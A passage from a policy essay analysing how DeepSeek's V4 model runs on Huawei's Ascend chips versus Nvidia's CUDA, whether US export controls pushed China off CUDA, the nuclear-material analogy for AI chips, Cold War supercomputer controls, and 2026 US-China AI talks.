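Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which the company began to open-source in August 2025. Chow and Chen reported that, hours after V4's release, Huawei's engineers explained in a livestream how they had adapted CANN and the new Ascend 950 chips to the model. DeepSeek had worked with them beforehand, and part of its paid service ran on Huawei's chips from the first day.

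Shan and colleagues count only CUDA and CANN as platforms that supported V4 properly at launch. A year earlier, only CUDA had done so for DeepSeek's V3 and R1. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a longer list that includes the smaller Chinese chipmakers Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads. The two counts probably use different standards, since getting a model to run is much easier than getting it to run well.

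AMD's experience shows how large that difference can be. On the day V4-Pro was released, AMD's MI355X chip ran it at one or two tokens per second for each user, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers then replaced slow general-purpose code with kernels written for the chip and got the 4-bit format working. In 26 days they made the model more than 100 times as fast on the same hardware.

This supports both men. Huang said that a model optimized for Nvidia would not run well on something else, and V4 was almost useless on AMD's chips at first. Patel doubted that such differences would keep anyone from switching, and a good team removed most of the difference in a month.

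Little of CUDA's own success on release day came from Nvidia's code. V4 ran well on Nvidia's chips through vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that outside developers maintain and part of the ecosystem Huang calls Nvidia's treasure. Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, was written for a dimension of 4,096, but V4-Pro has 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and for more than a week the program could produce nonsense without any error message, until SemiAnalysis wrote a fix.

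DeepSeek still treated CUDA as the standard in April. It checked its new kernels against handwritten CUDA versions and published the CUDA version of its main expert kernel. Ascend support for that kernel's library and several others came on September 30, more than five months after V4, according to *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), co-written by SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel. On December 1, DeepSeek disclosed how its latest small model, V4.1 Flash, was performing on Ascend, and it has now published the code it uses to serve the model there. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) notes that the same code supports Nvidia's Blackwell, so Huawei's users were getting DeepSeek's software alongside Nvidia's by winter, after having to wait for it in the spring.

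### Speed and cost

SemiAnalysis runs public tests of how fast and cheaply different chips serve the same model. In June, Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's GB300, a late Blackwell system, was the best of the systems they had tested running V4-Pro. SemiAnalysis later measured an August version of V4-Pro on the H200. DeepSeek's figures for Ascend come from two hours of its own traffic.

| Chip | Model | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Source |
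|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | V4-Pro, June | 50 | $0.156 (output) | Shan and colleagues |
| Nvidia H200 | V4-Pro, August version | 153 | $0.14 | SemiAnalysis |
| AMD MI355X | V4-Pro, release day | 1 to 2 | – | Shan and colleagues |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | V4.1 Flash, December | about 138 | – | TechNode |

These rows aren't a sound basis for ranking the chips because the tests differed. The GB300 test used prompts of 8,000 tokens, while the H200 test imitated the work of AI agents. DeepSeek was running a much smaller model and had already processed and saved most of the input. Still, Huawei's chips can clearly run a commercial service. A speed of 138 tokens a second is quick enough for almost any user, and half of the requests got their first token within 277 milliseconds.

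There are only estimates for a direct comparison. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates that a GB300 chip serves about three times as many tokens as Huawei's 950DT, and that both use about the same amount of electricity per token. That is much better for Huawei than Huang implied when he said China could make up for its chips with cheap energy.

However, a lab pays nearly three times as much to buy the same inference capacity from Huawei as from Nvidia, on rough figures. Huawei was quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT card in the autumn, so the three needed to match one Nvidia chip would cost over $110,000. Epoch AI's earlier comparison of the two companies' memory implies a price of roughly $40,000 for the Nvidia chip. Few companies would choose Huawei's chips at those prices if they could freely buy both.

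### Which chips trained V4

Running V4 on Huawei's chips is much easier than training it on them. According to Reuters, as quoted in The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei confirmed that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training but did not specify which part. DeepSeek's description of its training setup includes the number of tokens and the learning rates but doesn't name the chips.

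Training includes very different jobs. In pre-training, a model learns from trillions of tokens, and thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates. In much of post-training, separate copies of the model write answers and other programs score them, which is closer to inference. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as a 950DT at large training runs and about three times as fast at inference.

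According to a transcript that leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham thinks that allocation could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but he finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware.

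Pre-training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. At the speeds Cunningham assumes, 16,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips could do that in about two months. But Huawei had delivered few 950DTs by April, and its 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek trains. DeepSeek therefore probably did most of the pre-training on Nvidia's chips.

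Other Chinese teams have gone further. The delivery company Meituan announced in June that it had trained LongCat 2.0, another model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the run also took about 10²⁵ operations, probably on chips like Huawei's old 910B. Meituan has therefore apparently matched the scale of V4-Pro's pre-training without using Nvidia chips, although LongCat is well behind the best models. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports a smaller success. The Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 910Cs, adjusting all of its parameters.

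DeepSeek may try pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips next. Industry sources told a Chinese financial newspaper in November that DeepSeek planned to train its V5 model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes the Ascend 950 as the planned core hardware. If DeepSeek pre-trains a leading model on Ascend chips, it will lose its main remaining reason to depend on CUDA.

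### Who else is using Ascend

*Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model. Huawei needs DeepSeek for this because it has no leading lab of its own to prove that its chips work. DeepSeek needs Huawei because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's platform by 2028, or even 2027.

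Huang was most concerned about other countries, where Huawei has started to sell, though not on a large scale. In June, its cloud chief for Latin America was considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, 2026). Huawei began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on November 30 (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026).

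Huawei and several partners had also opened a data center on China's southern coast for foreign customers earlier that month. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), a Russian report, puts the data center's cost at about $150 million. Even if all of that had been spent on chips at the quoted price, it would have bought only about 4,000, around 1% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

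Foreign customers who use a finished model in a Chinese data center also don't have to learn CANN. They send in text and get text back, and they could change suppliers in an afternoon. They would depend more on Huawei if they bought its servers and wrote their own software to run on them, but Huawei has few chips to spare for export.

### Processors, phones and cars

Huang compared CUDA to x86, the set of basic instructions that Intel's and AMD's processors use, and to Arm, which almost all phones use. "These ecosystems are hard to replace," he told Patel. Intel spent billions of dollars trying to get x86 into phones and largely gave up in 2016, even though it had the world's best chip factories for much of that time. Microsoft's 2012 version of Windows for Arm failed partly because it couldn't run people's existing programs.

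A single determined company, however, can leave a platform even when millions of separate users can't. Apple moved its Mac computers from x86 to Arm between 2020 and 2023 with little trouble, because it controlled both the computers and the operating system and supplied software that translated old programs automatically.

DeepSeek is more like Apple in this respect. It has the source code for its own models, its engineers already write their own kernels, and a few models account for nearly all of its computing. A university laboratory with ten years of CUDA chemistry programs is more like a Windows user. Huang's warning against giving up half of the world's AI developers covered both kinds. He is probably right that most of them would find it hard to leave CUDA, but the few labs that make the leading open models would find it easiest, and he was worried about their models.

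When Patel gave Tesla and the iPhone as examples, Huang answered that people can easily change car brands. His reply applies to Tesla but not to the iPhone, which has its own operating system and apps. Chinese iPhone owners can still switch fairly easily, because they use WeChat for much of what they do on their phones, and it also works on Android.

AI software has something similar in vLLM and SGLang, which let developers serve a model without writing code for a particular chip. DeepSeek wrote most of V4's kernels in TileLang, a programming language that now supports Ascend as well as Nvidia. The more developers use tools like these, the less they depend on CUDA. But the tools still tend to work on CUDA first and run best there. In June, vLLM was much slower on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's.

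Huang conceded that Anthropic, Patel's other example, can use three companies' chips, but said that "a lot of work has to go into it". Anthropic does this work once for all of its customers, who don't need to know which chips they are using. With an open model, somebody has to do it for every chip people want to use. Huawei did it for V4 before the release, and AMD did it afterwards. Both had a strong reason to pay for the work themselves, so the people who downloaded V4 didn't have to.

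### Whether AI has made switching cheap

Patel had suggested to Huang that AI would weaken lock-in by writing kernels for any chip. If that worked perfectly, moving to a new chip would cost little more than the computing time.

AMD's results suggest that it didn't yet work that well in the summer of 2026. AMD is rich, has every reason to match Nvidia, and can use the best American coding models. Yet SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that four months after V4's release, AMD's chips still trailed Nvidia's B200 when serving many users at once. The cause was software, since AMD's MI355X has 1.5 times as much high-bandwidth memory as the B200 and AMD still had to improve its kernels.

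One likely reason is that a single kernel is easy to test, but a complete system can run without errors and still give bad answers. After Nvidia's mistake with TensorRT-LLM, it took people a week to notice the bad answers. A coding tool that wrote kernels in minutes would not have shortened that week unless it also checked the whole system.

AI may still have saved AMD and Huawei a lot of work, but the results don't separate its contribution from that of the engineers or of languages like TileLang, which reduce the work for both people and AI. Switching seems to be getting easier, but in 2026 skilled teams still needed weeks or months to get the best performance from a different chip. Better coding models could quickly shorten that time, and they would help Huawei's customers leave CANN as much as they would help Nvidia's customers leave CUDA.

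### How much of Huang's fear came true

Huang described several bad outcomes to Patel. In the mildest, a DeepSeek model would come out on Huawei first. V4 came out on Huawei and Nvidia at the same time, and DeepSeek's own code was available for Nvidia's CUDA earlier than for Huawei. In a worse outcome, the world's models would run best on non-American hardware, but Nvidia's GB300 is still the fastest system on which SemiAnalysis has tested V4. In the worst, open models would run only on a non-American platform. Nothing like that has happened, and DeepSeek would lose most of its users outside China if it restricted its models this way.

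He was right about the direction. Within about a year, CUDA went from the only platform that could run a new DeepSeek model at launch to one of two. American companies can still run V4 on Nvidia's chips just as well as before, so the United States has lost little so far. Nvidia has lost more, because Chinese companies that want to run the best Chinese models no longer need its chips. By July, Huang seemed fairly relaxed about Chinese models, telling Axios that Wall Street had misunderstood what DeepSeek and Kimi meant for chipmakers.

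### Whether the controls pushed China off CUDA

Huang blames American policy for China's move to Huawei, and the timing partly supports him. At the start of 2025, DeepSeek's models depended on CUDA. Washington stopped sales of the H20 that April, Huawei began opening CANN to outside developers in August, and by April 2026 DeepSeek and Huawei had V4 ready to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to spend engineers' time on slower, more expensive chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

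But Huawei announced both Ascend and CANN in 2018, four years before the first broad American controls on AI chips, and Beijing had wanted to depend less on foreign chips even before 2018. In *DeepSeek unveils new AI model adapted for Huawei chips* (2026), the state broadcaster CGTN presented V4 as a step toward an independent Chinese computing industry. When Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Beijing refused most of the chips.

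These facts are consistent with the view that Beijing and Huawei would have built an alternative anyway, and that the controls gave Chinese labs a reason to use it early. Chinese companies bought around 1.5 million H20s when they could, so they were in no hurry to leave Nvidia. Without the controls, Beijing would probably have had to force them to switch, and it might have waited until Huawei's chips were better. The controls may have made the switch happen a few years earlier, though V4 alone isn't enough to establish how many.

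Unlimited sales might not have kept DeepSeek from turning to Nvidia's rivals either. Anthropic and OpenAI can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford, and both have still made deals with its rivals, because there aren't enough chips and no lab likes to depend on one supplier. DeepSeek has the same reasons to do so, and the Chinese government also wants it to use domestic chips.

Huawei has taken over much of DeepSeek's inference, where Nvidia's advantage is smallest, but has made the least progress in pre-training, where the controls hurt China most. Cunningham concludes that the controls raise Chinese labs' costs and slow them down, but increasingly affect how they design their models rather than whether they can build them. Selling Nvidia's best chips to China now would therefore help DeepSeek most with pre-training, which it still finds hardest to do on Huawei's chips. The strongest remaining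 argument for Huang's policy is that these sales might also delay the training of V5 on Ascend, but that could happen only if Beijing let DeepSeek buy the chips.

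## Whether AI chips resemble nuclear material

Patel borrowed his most provocative argument against selling chips to China, a comparison to selling nuclear weapons, from Dario Amodei. Amodei seems to have first used it on January 20, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, six weeks after Trump agreed to H200 sales. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him calling the sales "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". TechRadar quotes the rest of the sentence, in which the seller is also "bragging that Boeing made the casings".

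### What Amodei was comparing

On a panel at the same meeting, the editor of The Economist asked Amodei about the administration's argument that selling chips would bind China into American supply chains. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that such reasoning might suit "telecom or something", but not a technology as significant as AI. He compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing would profit, and saying that America was winning because Boeing had made the casings.

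He repeated this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay published on January 26, according to Fortune (2026). In it, the person bragging about the casings stands for anyone who says that America "wins" by spreading its tech stack.

Amodei was therefore comparing two bad deals rather than two objects. In both, the seller is proud of the American part of the product and ignores what the whole product can do. The warhead corresponds to the AI that China might build with many chips. He thinks this AI could support a totalitarian state and possibly help it conquer other countries.

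The nuclear comparison is a fair reply to someone who counts only the benefits of a sale. But it can't show how much harm selling chips would do, because nobody has to weigh harms against benefits before refusing to sell North Korea a bomb. People who share Amodei's forecast of extremely powerful AI within a few years will probably find the comparison apt, and others will find it absurd. Huang's main precedent was telecommunications, which Amodei had set aside as different.

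### From warheads to uranium

Patel paraphrased Amodei's line when Huang asked why America should give up so much of the world's market. "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy," Huang said. Patel then brought up enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses, and said America still doesn't want to send it to other countries. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and "an illogical analogy". Zvi complains that Huang offered no argument, but Huang did give one a few minutes later, when Patel mentioned uranium again: "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves."

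Uranium is a better comparison for AI chips than a warhead is, because uranium is an ingredient with civilian uses. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) had already proposed to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Patel made the comparison most carefully when he said of AI that "it is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind."

However, Patel was wrong about the uranium trade, because countries routinely export enriched uranium. Most power reactors use uranium with 3% to 5% of the isotope U-235, while weapons use about 90%. American companies export reactor fuel under license, and the United States has a nuclear cooperation agreement with China. Enriching uranium to reactor grade takes about three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so suppliers normally require safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes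 a proposal, "Chips for Peace", that borrows from this arrangement. Participating countries would regulate advanced AI, share its benefits, and restrict chips for countries that stayed out.

If the US government treated chips like uranium, it might let China buy some under inspection, which is closer to the January 2026 licensing policy than to a ban. But no grade of chip is safe in the way that reactor fuel is. Reactor fuel won't explode in any quantity unless someone enriches it further, while a buyer can connect enough slow chips to do the work of fast ones.

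*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like nuclear material, and that training is like enrichment. This seems right, because chips and centrifuges both keep working for years, and their owners decide how far to train or enrich.

### Testing the comparison

| Feature | Enriched uranium | AI chips | Does the case for controls need chips to match uranium here? |
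|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian uses | Few, mainly reactor fuel | Very many | No, but refusing to sell costs more |
| Buyer can make it | China and North Korea both do | China does, but too few | No, if a sale still adds a lot |
| Path to harm | Short once a country has weapons-grade material | Long | No, if the eventual harm is large |
| Small amounts | Enough for a bomb | Nearly harmless | No |
| Inspection | Difficult but established | Mostly undeveloped | No |

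In a review of 43 works, Hatz found that critics of the nuclear analogy often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose one. Huang made a similar point at Stanford a month after the interview. He said that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

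Most of those people own a graphics card for games, so we can't infer much from the billion about 100,000 data-center chips working together. Huang made a stronger point when he added that someone who starts from the atomic bomb "can't finish a thought". AI chips have many civilian benefits, which the bomb lacks, and a fair case for controls has to weigh those benefits against the harm.

Huang's argument that China can make its own chips doesn't refute the nuclear comparison. North Korea makes its own nuclear weapons, but selling it more would still be a terrible idea. A sale matters because of how much it adds to what the buyer already has, and in 2026 Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Amodei agrees with Huang that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another", and expects controls to delay this by a few years at most. Nuclear nonproliferation is more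 ambitious, since it aims to keep most countries from ever getting nuclear weapons.

Chips are also further from the harm than nuclear material is. The uranium is the hardest part of a simple uranium bomb to get. An AI cyberattack takes chips, a trained model, somebody willing to use it and a target that hasn't fixed its software. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its benchmark scores. This is good evidence that chips lead to capable models, but it doesn't show whether those models lead to disasters.

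Nuclear material has no equivalent of a published AI model, which anyone can copy for free. Chip controls can't undo the release of a model's weights, but they can still limit how many copies a country runs, so chips remain worth controlling even after a model is released.

AI chips and nuclear material differ most in the quantities that matter. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that much metal would fit in a large water bottle. Losing track of it would be an emergency, but losing track of 1,000 H200s would not, since that is 1% of what American licenses were understood to allow a single Chinese company. Chip controls can therefore work despite some smuggling, while nuclear controls can't. On the other hand, a bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, and Patel insisted that compute has no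 such threshold, so his own argument fits uranium rather badly.

Chips are much harder to inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can measure radiation, weigh declared material and find traces of enrichment in dust. Chips give off no radiation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it likely that a government could hide clusters of 5,000 chips. A cluster of that size built from H200 servers would draw about 6.5 megawatts before cooling. Twenty such clusters would hold 100,000 chips. The paper also estimates that the computing power chips deliver per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need about a tenth of the electricity after five years.

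Finding the chips wouldn't show what they were being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Even perfect software would only show that somebody was training a model, not whether the model was for medicine or hacking.

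*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that chips could be easier to manage than uranium, because manufacturers can build security into them. For example, a chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit cluster size. This advantage may come too late for the years that worried Patel. Ansari cites an estimate that meters for counting a chip's operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If companies had started in April 2026, the meters would be in wide use by late 2031 at the earliest.

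Poor inspection weakens the case for licensed sales more than the case for a ban, because a ban doesn't depend on how the buyer behaves, although it still has to stop smuggling.

### Microprocessors, memory and electricity

Huang also argued that Patel's reasoning led to an absurd conclusion. He named microprocessors and DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, then said, "You might as well say it to electricity." All three help to train and run AI models, and if that were enough to justify a ban, America could sell China almost nothing that goes into a data center.

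This would defeat the argument that America should withhold anything that contributes to a dangerous model, but a sensible version of Patel's argument also depends on how much the product contributes, whether the buyer can replace it and the downsides of refusing to sell it. China has plenty of electricity, and America couldn't send it any across the Pacific. Ordinary processors and memory have many other uses, and China can get many of them elsewhere. AI chips contribute much more and are much harder to replace.

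Patel answered, correctly, that the United States controls the technology for making the most advanced DRAM, along with many chipmaking tools. The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for making DRAM at 18nm or below, and controls on high-bandwidth memory itself followed in December 2024. Huang replied that American companies sell a lot of DRAM and CPUs to China, "and I think it's right". They do sell them, because the controls mainly cover the most advanced products and the tools for making them. Patel's examples show that a government can restrict advanced technology while allowing other sales, but they don't show that the current limits on AI chips are set at the right level.

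Zvi counters that Huang's argument is too broad. Taken literally, the claim that any additional American sale is beneficial would justify selling China the newest Vera Rubin systems, which Huang himself said were for the United States.

### Supercomputers as a precedent

A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article suggested that the Cray supercomputers of the Cold War were a closer comparison. Like AI chips, they were expensive general-purpose machines that only a few companies could make. Washington restricted them partly because they could help design nuclear weapons.

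From 1950 to 1994, America and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. In 1977, the Carter administration stopped the American company Control Data from selling the Soviet Union a powerful computer for weather forecasting. Soviet computing stayed years behind, partly because of the controls. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable parts, and planners had chosen in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 to use its software. The Soviet Union still built an enormous nuclear arsenal, because its weapon designers could manage with much weaker machines.

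The controls also encouraged other countries to build their own computers. In the mid-1960s, the United States delayed the sale of powerful computers for France's nuclear weapons program. France started a national computer industry in 1966, at great expense and with little commercial success, and tested a hydrogen bomb two years later. In the 1980s, India asked for a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon and got a weaker model than it wanted. It set up its own supercomputer center in 1988 and had a working machine by 1991, built with processors from a British company.

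American exporters lost business too. A panel of the US National Academies estimated in 1987 that national security export controls were costing the economy about $9 billion a year, only part of which came from controls on supercomputers.

Something like Huang's reductio eventually happened. By 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4, an ordinary desktop computer, was fast enough to fall under the export limits, and Apple ran an advertisement that surrounded it with tanks. The government responded by raising the limits, as it did several times in those years. Any fixed threshold for AI chips will also have to be raised, or it will end up covering products that anyone can buy.

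The most relevant case is from 2015, when the US government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade to Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. Chinese engineers finished the upgrade a few years late with their own accelerators. In June 2016, another Chinese supercomputer took first place using processors designed in China, and it was almost three times as fast as Tianhe-2. Work on those processors had begun before the ban, but the ban gave the Chinese government a strong reason to keep paying for them. Ansari describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of export controls, where very strict rules speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones invite evasion.

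This helps Huang's argument less than it might appear to. The 2016 machine needed about 41,000 processors, a number a government can order for one prestigious project at almost any price. Chinese AI labs need millions of chips and must keep replacing them. Faster computers were also only a convenience for bomb designers, whereas AI labs can't train or run a model without compute. Controls on AI chips should therefore slow China down more than the Cold War controls slowed Soviet weapons development. They also withhold more from everyone in China who wants the chips for harmless purposes.

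## Whether talks with China could limit dangerous uses

Huang told Patel that the way to keep people from using AI as a weapon was to talk to the Chinese. By late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments were holding talks and had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to Washington, to keep humans involved in military decisions. They had not announced any way to check whether either side complies.

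### What Huang proposed

Huang twice called for talks with China about AI. After Patel's first question about Mythos, Huang said that making China an enemy was probably not the best way to create a safe world. He called it essential that American and Chinese AI researchers "are actually talking", and that both sides try to agree on "what not to use the AI for". Later, he said there should be talks with researchers, China and "all the countries".

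Huang did not say who would take part, how anyone would check compliance, or what would happen to a country that broke its promise. Researchers at a Chinese lab can't make commitments for the Chinese army or intelligence services, so governments would have to join at some point.

Huang also didn't say which uses to rule out, and the choice is difficult for hacking. He welcomed AI's skill at finding bugs, but a company checking its own software and a spy looking for a way in would ask a model for much the same thing. The two countries could hardly ban bug-hunting without giving up one of their best defenses. They would have to agree on targets or purposes instead, for example by promising not to hack hospitals or power grids.

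Huang presented talks as a better answer than withholding chips. But America could hold the talks he proposed without selling China any chips, so someone who agrees with Patel about chips could still support the talks.

### The 2015 promise on hacking

The two countries have tried something similar before. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also set up regular high-level talks on cybercrime, with a hotline for urgent problems.

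The agreement restricted spying according to its purpose, and still allowed spying for national security. If Chinese hackers copied files from an American aircraft maker, they broke the agreement if they meant to help a Chinese manufacturer, but not if they only wanted to inform China's air force. Investigators could see that the files had been taken, but usually not who read them afterwards.

The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. In June 2016 it reported that the number of networks they had broken into had fallen from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi's September 2015 agreement on hacking, so the agreement can't explain all of it. FireEye attributed the decline partly to Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military and partly to American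 pressure. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014, and American officials were threatening sanctions in the weeks before Obama and Xi met.

Others doubted that China had stopped at all. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported an attempted break-in by hackers linked to the Chinese government on the day after the announcement. In 2018, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute examined similar Chinese promises to the United States, Germany and Australia, and concluded that commercial spying had continued in all three countries, often with more skill. In November of that year, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement, which China denied.

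The agreement may have helped for a year or two, though some of the decline could just mean that the hackers had become harder to detect. The threat of sanctions probably did more than the promise itself, and Huang's proposal included no threat.

### Geneva, Lima and the scientists

Huang told Patel that research dialogue with China was "glaringly missing". That was an exaggeration, because scientists from the two countries had been meeting for years and their governments had held one round of talks on AI.

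American and Chinese officials held those talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Joe Biden left office. Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation, later argued for chip controls before the Senate on behalf of Anthropic, so he evidently saw no contradiction between talking to China and withholding chips from it.

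In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could inspect the other's command systems, and neither had to give up anything it was known to want. The statement still has some value because officers in either country can cite it against anyone who proposes letting a machine decide.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and signed a statement proposing several "red lines" for AI. The signers included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the field, and Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists. One red line was that no AI system should be able to independently carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or similar harm.

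Researchers from both countries had named something that AI should not do, which is almost exactly what Huang asked for two years later. This didn't stop the labs, and by April 2026 Mythos could attack a simulated, undefended company network from start to finish. It is debatable whether that crossed the line, but the scientists had no power to enforce it.

### The September summit

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Huang attended the first two summits, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

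The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. Economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on September 20 while preparing for the Washington summit, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said this round of trade talks included the two sides' first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, so the talks were very different from the conversation between researchers that Huang had in mind.

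Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, wrote that the two presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The White House published its list of results a few hours later, and the Chinese government followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The governments had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and had agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents.

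The White House announcement called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the two leaders had agreed to use that name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese announcement still called it AI. The difference in wording hardly matters by itself, but the two governments will need to agree on harder definitions, such as what counts as an incident.

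ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the meeting left the competition over technology unresolved.

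### Huang's later appeal and the officials' answers

Huang repeated his call for talks in an interview he recorded in October, a month before he resigned. EconoTimes' *Former Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says U.S.-China Dialogue Matters for AI Safety* (2026) reports that he wanted Washington and Beijing to keep discussing AI safety and described China as a rival, not an enemy. In April he had called China an adversary.

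Officials in both countries were saying similar things, though there is no sign that they were responding to him. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on September 28 that China was willing to continue the AI dialogue with the United States and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

In New York on November 10, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the talks. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He also said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and urged both sides to put cooperation first and manage their differences, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026).

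Bessent agreed with Huang about talks but not about chips. Like Patel, he wanted American labs to keep a head start. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy. He also said American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

### The week of the Shenzhen meeting

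On Monday, November 16, the Commerce Department announced the rule that stopped Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American chips abroad. The United States had just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. China News Service reported that Mao Ning of the Chinese foreign ministry, asked about the agreement that day, objected to "closed and exclusive" groups in AI. The chip rule took effect on Thursday, the day Trump and Xi met.

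The meeting went ahead anyway. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the official Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control. Trump named super intelligence, energy and farm products as areas for more cooperation.

Bessent described a more specific result to CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. Later in the interview, he said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

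The first promise would cover a drone that chooses its own target, while the second might cover only the order to begin a campaign. Either goes beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account doesn't mention military decisions, so it isn't clear what Xi thinks he agreed to.

The incident channel was also still vague. Bessent had said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither the channel nor a new round of the dialogue. Trump and Xi may return to the subject in mid-December, when they are due to meet at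 the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Paris Call and the United Nations

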